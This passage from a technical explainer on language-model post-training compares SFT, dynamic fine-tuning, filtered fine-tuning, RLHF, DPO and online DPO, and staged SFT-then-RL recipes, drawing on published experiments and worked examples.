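$$\nabla\ln\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, and each success has a weight of one over its probability. If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 tries, the weight is 1,000. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalization to this weight, because it makes the model fit low-probability examples. They propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, treated as a constant when computing the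 gradient.

For a token with probability *p*, SFT raises the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, and DFT raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.01, DFT's push is a hundred times weaker. Reverse KL has the same extra factor of *p*, so it also teaches the model little about tokens to which it assigns low probability. DFT's optimum also no longer matches the expert's distribution. If the expert writes "Hello" 60 percent of the time and "Hi" 40 percent, the optimum is to always write "Hello".

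For mathematics, this seems to be a good trade. After training on 100,000 worked problems, the researchers measured average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

On olympiad problems, SFT lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 15.9 to 12.6 percent, and DFT raised it to 27.1 percent. Some of DFT's lead may come from sampling tokens from the models' unmodified probabilities, which favors a method that concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Always choosing the most probable token might have helped the SFT models.

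### Training on filtered samples

Filtered fine-tuning uses the same loss as SFT but, like reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers. The model generates several answers, a reward model or an automatic check selects the good ones, and the model is fine-tuned on those. *Best-of-n* selection keeps the answer with the highest reward out of *n*. *Expert iteration* repeats the cycle, using each new model to generate the next batch of answers.

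With the same three answers and an exact reward, the training targets are as follows.

| Target | Best answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Preferred answers in human comparisons | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Best of 2 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers is a noisy version of best-of-2. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the rewards, so it removes bad answers faster than RLHF does for a similar gain in the best answer.

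A different filter, which keeps each of the reference model's answers with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, gives exactly RLHF's target π*. Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any answer can have. With β = 1, the filter keeps every copy of the best answer, 37 percent of the second and 14 percent of the third, so the kept answers are in the proportions 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. SFT on them is behavior cloning of π*, and it minimizes forward KL instead of RLHF's reverse KL. When high rewards are rare, the filter discards nearly all the answers.

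If an answer earns a reward *R* of 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, filtered fine-tuning is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model that wrote the samples. For any positive *z*, *z* is at least 1 + ln *z*, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,R\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[R\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

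The right side is the log-likelihood of the answers that passed, up to terms that do not depend on π. SFT on those answers therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate. Wu and colleagues credit this interpretation to 2025 work by Qin and Springenberg. The bound is exact while the model equals $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so expert iteration is ordinary reinforcement learning if the model takes a single small step before writing new answers. If it trains fully on each batch, it is imitating the answers from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ that passed.

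The filter checks only the outcome, so SFT also copies the bad steps in successful attempts, such as the software agents reading the same file repeatedly. The model learns nothing from failed answers, whereas DPO and most reinforcement learning algorithms use them to make such answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues also used best-of-*n* without training on the results. In their dialogue test, the best of 128 samples was about as good as DPO's answers or slightly worse, but this method required generating 128 answers to every question.

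### What the equivalences leave out

The theorems describe where training would end if it reached the exact optimum, but with limited data there can be many such endpoints. Suppose people have only compared answers A and B and always preferred A, and the reference gives equal probability to A, B and a third answer, C. A policy that writes A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent has a DPO loss of 0.105 at β = 1. One that writes A 1 percent of the time, B 0.01 percent and C the rest has a lower loss, 0.010, although nobody has judged C. RLHF would let the policy write C, score it with the reward model and apply the KL penalty to it. Whether this helps depends on how the reward model scores an answer unlike any in its data.

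Exact optimization is also infeasible. Suppose an answer has a reward 10 points above all others, the reference model produces it once in a million samples, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy would produce this answer 99.8 percent of the time, but a policy that learns from its own samples may never generate it and so never receive its reward. A single demonstration, or a comparison that happens to include the answer, would raise its probability directly.

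The condition on model classes rarely holds exactly either. A reward model usually scores the finished answer as a whole, while a policy's reward has to be a sum of token log probabilities, each computed without access to later tokens. Even when both start from the same network, one may be easier to learn from a given set of comparisons, in which case RLHF and DPO arrive at different policies.

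## Why a separate reward model often works better

In the first DPO experiments, direct fitting did at least as well as RLHF, but most later comparisons have favored training on fresh samples. The later results are surprising because RLHF seems to have no information that DPO lacks. No person looks at the new answers that the policy writes during training, so the reward model's scores for them rest entirely on the original human comparisons and the pretrained network, which DPO also uses. By the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, processing a dataset can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. This suggests that direct fitting, which also takes less compute, should do at least as well.

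### A controlled comparison

PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that a performance gap between them is hard to interpret. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues therefore used the DPO loss in both arms of their experiment. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, using about 93,000 human comparisons.

1. SFT on human-written summaries produces the starting model.
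2. For direct fitting, DPO trains this model on the comparisons.
3. For the two-stage method, the same comparisons train a reward model, which is the same SFT model with one linear layer added.
4. The policy then writes 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and the worst.

The two-stage version is called *online DPO*. Both methods took the same number of training steps with the same settings. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. Online DPO's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about that size with smaller fractions of the comparisons.

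Online DPO also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, and it helped more than a second pass of ordinary DPO. To check that the models weren't just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers computed the training objective, which combines the fit to the comparisons with the distance from the reference policy. The extra round of online DPO improved this objective too.

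This setup nearly meets the conditions under which RLHF and direct fitting provably give the same result, yet their results differed. The researchers considered five possible explanations before proposing their own.

### Fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, attribute the advantage to the fresh samples themselves. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people to relabel all the comparisons and evaluate the results. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with IPO, a relative of DPO, on four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, policies trained on fresh samples generally did better.

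Tang and colleagues tested whether online training works better because a changing policy produces more varied answers. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. On three of the datasets, this policy did little better than one trained on the original comparisons, even though it had seen exactly the same answers as the online run. On the chat data, it came much closer to the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

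Training on better answers did not help much either. When both answers in each pair came from a fully trained, high-scoring online policy, direct fitting improved only slightly on the SFT model. It worked better with pairs that resembled the starting model's own output.

Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how fresh samples help. The reward model only predicts which answer people would prefer, so its labels contain no new human preferences. With enough computation, one could find the best policy for a given reward model without sampling. Both points are right, but real training has a limited number of steps, and a step on answers the policy would rarely produce may do little to improve the ones it does produce.

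### Staying close to the reference policy

A more specific explanation is that DPO has a weaker hold on the policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze this in terms of *coverage*. The reference policy covers a policy π if no answer is much more probable under π than under the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

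They prove that DPO is guaranteed a good result only if this condition holds for every possible policy with a single constant *C*. RLHF needs it only for policies within a limited reverse KL of the reference policy. This is because DPO, unlike RLHF, has no penalty for moving probability to an answer that nobody has compared. RLHF's penalty is the reverse KL, which is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer the reference policy never produces.

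Even the weaker condition may not hold. A policy with a reverse KL of only 0.9 can still produce, one time in ten, an answer that the reference policy produces about once in 220,000 times. Comparisons between the reference policy's answers would probably not include that answer, so the reward model could badly misjudge it.

Song and colleagues also tested a partial fix, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). It trains on the fixed comparisons with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, HyPO beat DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and had a lower reverse KL. It also did better on general chat benchmarks. Weak anchoring therefore seems to explain part of the gap.

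Swamy and colleagues doubt that regularization explains all of the gap. Adding the penalty to DPO does not make it perform as well as fully online methods, and SimPO, which has no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. They also note that both sides of their experiment used the same form of regularization. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss keeps the policy close to the reference only on the answers in the training pairs, and in online DPO the model wrote those answers itself.

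### Easier optimization, or wider data

Fresh samples might also make the optimum easier to find without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having the policy also answer the prompts from the SFT dataset. This nearly tripled the amount of ranked data but barely changed the win rate.

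Another possibility is that reward models can learn from a wider range of data than policies can. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the goal without crossing a wall is better than anything else, which it can learn from almost any mixture of routes, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. The human comparisons included summaries from many different models, so to test this the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o picked the better one.

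With this dataset, online DPO still improved a model that had been through ordinary DPO, so wide data can't fully explain the gains. But online DPO starting from the SFT model now did only about as well as ordinary DPO. The researchers expected this, because that round mostly replaces GPT-4o's labels on the SFT model's answers with the reward model's. The result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that direct fitting works best on answers close to the starting model's own. Part of the original 10 to 12 points probably came from training on other models' summaries.

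### Judging is easier to learn than writing

The remaining possible explanation is that reward models generalize better. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of scoring model on the same comparisons: a separate reward model, a policy that scores an answer by its total log probability, and a DPO policy that scores it by the log-ratio of its probability to the reference model's. The separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the DPO policy was the least accurate. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. The separate reward model therefore did generalize better in this task, but all three models started from the same network and data, so the difference still needs an explanation.

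One proposed explanation is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. For example, if the task is to find two factors of 8,051, a model can check the answer "83 × 97" with one multiplication. To write that answer without showing any working first, it has to find the factors before it produces the first token. This difference in difficulty is called a *generation-verification gap*. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient general method for finding them.

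The same contrast exists between a reward and the policy that is optimal for it. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy chooses tokens in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a)=\ln\sum_{y\text{ starting with }(s,a)}e^{r(y)}$$

The reward *r* scores only the finished answer, while *Q* has to account for every way the answer could continue after the next token. In a maze, *r* only has to represent where the goal is, while *Q* has to represent how to reach it from every position. DPO fits the equivalent of *Q* directly to the comparisons, whereas RLHF fits *r* to them and then uses computation to find the policy. Swamy describes this as handling the complexity with computation instead of data.

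The argument also assumes that neural networks can learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. It needs this assumption because the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, so the search for one covers as many functions as the search for the other. Many experiments support the assumption, although researchers disagree about why it holds.

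Given that premise, fitting the reward model tends to find a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. This excludes policies that are not optimal for any simple judge. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the policy class contains the optimal policy for every simple judge and the optimization is exact, RLHF gives the same result as direct fitting restricted to those optimal policies. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first. The advantage of RLHF is consistent with the data processing inequality because the preference for simple judges is an assumption about the task, not information from the comparisons. If people's preferences were very complicated, the assumption would not help.

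The assumption seems reasonable for summarization. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

### Two predictions

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online DPO should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways. In both tests, they took a model trained with ordinary DPO and gave it a further round of training with online DPO.

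The first experiment used two-word summaries to make writing easier. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

They then made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. The models could not see the reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference text, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

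Both results agree with the hypothesis, but other explanations also predict them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than 53-token ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers a larger share of them, and coverage should matter less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference will rank summaries poorly, and a poor ranking should not help under any of the explanations.

The hypothesis also implies that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons, because direct fitting would then have the data to learn the more complicated function. But the gap showed no sign of shrinking as the data increased to the full dataset. The researchers infer that summarization needs far more data, which may be true but makes the prediction hard to test. The study tested only one kind of task and fairly small models, and it relied mostly on one judge, GPT-4o. Swamy expects the advantage to be larger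 in long conversations and agent tasks, where the best policy requires more planning.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that policies score responses less accurately because they also have to learn to generate them. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. In that case, a model that originally solved a problem once in a billion attempts could learn to score every correct solution above every incorrect one and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

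They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A policy trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes never wrote a correct route, but it judged 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0 percent of a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues argue that reward models generalize better because they depend less on exact wording. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which largely reflects meaning. Training it to prefer one answer therefore tends to raise its score for others that mean the same thing. Training a policy makes particular tokens more likely, and this can make a paraphrase less likely. In a simple test, the models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement.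 On paraphrases of those statements, reward models were right every time and policies only about 2 percent of the time.

The researchers also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback comparisons. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Test data | Reward model | Policy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
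| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Reward models do not generalize better to every kind of new data. Razin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either type on unfamiliar subjects, as the last row shows.

These results weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, since a policy can learn to judge without learning to write. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation-verification gap may still explain why DPO produces worse writers. The policy that could check routes but not produce them shows that a model may gain little writing ability from comparisons. Reinforcement learning would not have helped this policy either, because it never wrote a correct route to reward.

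Tang and colleagues also found that a policy's accuracy on fixed comparisons is a poor guide to how well it writes. Their directly fitted policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the comparisons correctly, while policies trained on fresh samples stayed below 50 percent but wrote better answers.

### When the advantage shrinks or reverses

Direct fitting can also work better than using a separate reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that, with exact optimization, RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward models, the policies or both are too limited to represent the right function. If only the reward model is too limited, for example, RLHF optimizes the wrong target, and DPO avoids that error by skipping the reward model. For the limited-data setting, Shi and colleagues construct a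 sparse-reward problem in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. Razin and colleagues caution that this result relies on unusual models and an estimation method tailored to that reward.

Experiments give some support to the idea that models learn to judge answers before they learn to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned several families of models on invented facts and found that they could recognize a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. With little exposure, a model could recognize correct statements well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more exposure, as Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis would predict, although it never closed for one 3.8-billion-parameter model. However, facts are simpler than preferences, and these models learned from text instead of comparisons.

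Larger models may benefit more from training on judgments. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on pairwise judgments of their answers had a win rate against the original models of 54.6 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion. These figures don't show how the results of direct fitting would have changed with size. Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches with larger policies, and the gap between them persisted.

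There is a negative result from a related setting, which uses demonstrations and an automatic checker instead of comparisons. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose simulated failures in AI training runs. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised its score on the hard problems from 0.31 to 0.785. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning then added only 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problems, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones.

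Sagtani and Garg suggest this is because most of the errors left after SFT were the same in every sample. They used GRPO, which learns by comparing the scores of several answers to the same prompt. When every answer contains the same mistake and gets the same score, there is no difference to learn from.

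## How chatbots are trained in stages, and what each stage adds

OpenAI developed the training method that became standard for chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. They trained it on demonstrations, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its answers, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward its answers received. They called the result InstructGPT.

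### One prompt through the stages

One of their test prompts asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. That is a likely continuation if the prompt comes from a worksheet, and pretraining only teaches a model what is likely to come next. If the prompt were part of the fine-tuning data, it would go through three stages:

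1. A labeler writes a story, and the model learns to predict its tokens. This is SFT, and it makes stories more probable and further assignments less probable.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several stories, and a labeler ranks them. A second model trains on the rankings and learns to score stories. The language model itself does not change.
3. The language model writes a new story, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring stories more probable. No person reads the new story.

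| Stage | Prompts used for InstructGPT | What people supply for each prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | A written answer | The language model |
| Reward modeling | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | The language model |

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the researchers shifted the scale to give the labelers' demonstrations an average score of 0. Suppose the new story scores 1.2, above the average demonstration. If the story is now 55 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the log-ratio is 4, and a KL penalty with β = 0.05 lowers the reward to 1.0. Another network, the *value function*, predicts the reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. If it predicted 0.6, the reward was higher than expected, and PPO makes the story's tokens more probable. Liu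 and colleagues explain that PPO also clips each update so that one batch of scores can't move the policy far from the version that generated the answers.

Supervised fine-tuning took about 0.13 percent as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and reinforcement learning took about 1.6 percent. InstructGPT did write the story about the frog in French, although more than 96 percent of its fine-tuning data was in English.

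### What reinforcement added to the early models

OpenAI had already tested this order of training on a narrower task, summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with SFT on about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. Labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used PPO to fine-tune the SFT model to score higher on it.

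Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61 percent of the time, but preferred those from an SFT model ten times as large only 43 percent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers gave the top score to 45 percent of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, 20 percent of those from the SFT model of the same size, and 23 percent of those written by humans.

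The largest improvement was in how much of the post a summary covered. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a date. In the SFT model's summary, he has a date at the beach with someone he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. The reinforced model's summary mentions that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. The reinforced models also learned to write longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

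InstructGPT extended the method to the range of requests OpenAI's customers made. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in 73 percent of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. People who had not labeled any of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it.

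These rates measure what the later stages add to a given SFT model. They don't show that comparisons are a better use of money than more demonstrations, because the reinforced models were trained using more human data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that collecting an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations was too expensive. OpenAI's later project on summarizing books tested the two options against each other, and adding comparisons clearly beat adding demonstrations.

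### Why comparisons come second

If labelers had compared GPT-3's raw responses to the frog prompt, they would have been ranking lists of assignments. After SFT, the model writes stories, so labelers can rank them by quality. The reward model also needs to be trained on the kind of answer it will score. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were therefore between answers from SFT models, with some from models trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time.

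Comparing answers takes less time than writing one, and ranking several at once yields more comparisons for the same work. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. But each answer appears in several comparisons, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update.

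People can also rank answers that they could not have written. The Reddit experiment is a mild example, since labelers preferred summaries from the models trained with reinforcement learning to the demonstrations those models had first learned to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues expect reward models to be more practical than demonstrations for tasks where producing a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time.

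The judgments are noisy, though. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices correctly predicted about 70 percent of the other labelers' choices. In the summarization project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

### Adding a stage for checkable problems

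In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so reinforcement learning needs no reward model. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, puts it last, after SFT and a round of DPO on comparisons. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) describes the DPO stage as optional for reasoning models, where it strengthens particular behaviors, such as following instructions precisely.

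DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested what happens without SFT by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason, but it mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read. Checking only the final answer does not reward clear writing. The company therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on demonstrations of readable reasoning, a step it called a "cold start".

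In a more recent experiment on mathematics, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 46,000 problems, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems. The second stage raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by about 5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and by about 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model.

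Reinforcement also changed behavior that mathematics scores don't measure. The Qwen model had copied the long-winded style of the demonstrations, and reinforcement cut its solutions from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the model scored 24.6 percent after SFT, no better than guessing, and 40.6 percent after reinforcement, although it had trained only on mathematics. Reinforcement is unlikely to have taught the model much science, so it may have undone some harm from SFT.

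### Why reinforcement learning needs a good start

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is right is $1-(1-p)^{64}$.

| Success rate *p* | Chance of a success in 64 samples | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.0099 |
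| 0.05 | 96% | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.25 |

If all 64 sampled answers fail, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Taking more samples solves only part of the problem, because updates are also small on average when the right answer is improbable. In a simple model with two options, right and wrong, the average policy-gradient update to the log-odds of the right one is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. The update is 475 times larger at *p* = 0.05 than at 0.0001. SFT doesn't have this problem because its updates are largest for answers the model gives low probability.

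In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model started reinforcement learning after SFT with about 60 percent of its answers correct. Two methods that skipped a separate SFT stage started near zero and had not passed 30 percent after 500 steps. Each update used a group of eight answers per problem. If every problem had a success rate of 60 percent, about 98 percent of these groups would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with only about 8 percent at a success rate of 1 percent.

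R1-Zero shows that a strong pretrained model may already succeed often enough to start reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes SFT as essential when the model is unfamiliar with the task or cannot produce enough correct samples, but notes that models trained with SFT can generalize less well than those trained with reinforcement learning.

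### Which demonstrations prepare a model best

For InstructGPT, the choice of prompts mattered more than the amount of data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model's only 27 percent, even though the SFT model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts. The public collections are mostly tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, whereas most of OpenAI's customers wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

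When reinforcement learning follows SFT, a good SFT model is one that improves a lot during that stage. Developers have disagreed about how much SFT is best. DeepSeek reported that a cold start, an initial round of SFT, was necessary, while Meta warned in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain the reinforcement learning stage. At some companies, separate teams run the two stages, and each tries to raise its own scores.

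Kang and colleagues tested whether a better SFT score leads to a better final model. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, using over a million GPU-hours. In one set of experiments on Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in final accuracy. They found several ways for the two to come apart:

- With Mistral NeMo 12B, repeating the same demonstrations kept improving the SFT score for four passes, but the final score stopped improving after two.
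- Training on the shortest solutions raised that model's SFT score faster than training on a random selection. After reinforcement, the model trained on the shortest ones was clearly worse.
- SFT greatly improved Qwen3 4B before reinforcement. But the more passes it made over the data, the worse it was afterwards.

A better predictor of final accuracy is *pass@64*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40 percent of the time. A scores higher on a single attempt, 50 percent to 40 percent. But A's pass@64 is still 50 percent, while B's is nearly 100 percent, so reinforcement can work on every problem for B. Kang and colleagues found that ranking candidate sets of demonstrations by SFT accuracy gave a rank correlation of about 0.7 with final accuracy.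 Ranking them by pass@64 gave 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral.

With a correlation of 0.7, a better SFT score is usually a good sign, but it is least reliable for choosing between good candidates, which is when developers most need it. The log loss on held-out demonstrations also worked well for choosing the number of passes over one dataset, because it rises when a model starts to memorize. The InstructGPT researchers had seen this loss rise after one pass but continued to 16, because the results scored higher on the reward model and labelers preferred them. Kang and colleagues' findings suggest that this may not have given the best starting point for reinforcement learning, though they tested only mathematics and only GRPO.

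The content of the demonstrations matters too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on a popular set of general instructions, saved copies along the way and gave each the same reinforcement training. The more SFT steps a copy had taken, the worse it performed after reinforcement. The paper concludes that reinforcement works best when applied directly to the pretrained model.

That conclusion seems too broad. It holds for a capable model trained on demonstrations that had little to do with the reinforcement learning task. Llama 3.1 8B had much more to gain from worked solutions in mathematics, because it could rarely solve the problems without them. SFT can help a model find correct answers, but it can also narrow the range of answers the model tries. Which effect is larger depends on what the model could already do.

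### Cloning that leaves room to explore

Robotics has the same problem, and practice is more expensive there. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, ask how to clone a demonstrator so that reinforcement learning can improve the result. Their minimum requirement is that the policy should sometimes try every action the demonstrator would try. A policy π meets it with parameter γ > 0 if, in every state,

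$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge\gamma\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid s)$$

With γ = 0.01, the learner may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action.

Plain cloning can fail this test completely. Suppose a robot can grip a cup from above or from the side, and the demonstrator grips it from the side 10 percent of the time. If the data contain three grips in this state, there is a 73 percent chance that all three are from above. A clone that copies the observed frequencies then never grips from the side, so γ is 0. If some cups can only be picked up from the side, the robot will never discover this by practicing with this policy.

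The proposed remedy is to copy the demonstrator's probable behavior given the data, its *posterior distribution*, instead of the observed frequencies. Starting from the assumption that every mix of the two grips is equally likely, the average over all mixes after *n* grips, *k* of them from the side, gives the side grip a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is 20 percent after three grips from above and 0.1 percent after 1,000. The policy therefore experiments less and copies more closely where it has more demonstrations.

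Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that cloning is nearly the best possible method if the only goal is performance before reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that it can still be useless as a starting point for reinforcement learning. For any small ε, there are problems on which a clone trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of ruling out every policy within ε of the demonstrator's performance. On the same problems, no amount of practice with the clone reveals a good policy. Their version of cloning avoids this and performs no worse than the standard clone before reinforcement learning. With diffusion policies, it also made reinforcement learning more effective on simulated and real robot tasks.

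A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the strict version of this failure can't happen in text. But a probability of one in a million has much the same effect over 64 samples. The idea also fits the finding that pass@64 falls when a model settles too early on one way of solving a problem.

### Demonstrations and rewards in one update

In the two-stage order, developers typically don't reuse the demonstrations once SFT is over, as *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. A model that forgets something useful during reinforcement then has no example to relearn it from. Another survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), gives a related reason for mixing the stages, which is that an abrupt switch from one to the other can be brittle. Several methods therefore use demonstrations and rewards together:

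- LUFFY adds an expert's solution to the group of answers that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training and uses SFT on problems the model could not solve.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem if every attempt fails, and GRPO otherwise.
- The method in *SRFT* (2025) applies both a supervised and a reinforcement loss to demonstrations and to the model's own answers, in every update.

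LUFFY gives GRPO something to learn from when the model always fails. Suppose seven of the model's own answers score 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the expert's solution is 7/8 above average and each of the others is 1/8 below. But training makes only the expert's solution more probable, so on hard problems the method is close to SFT on one example at a time.

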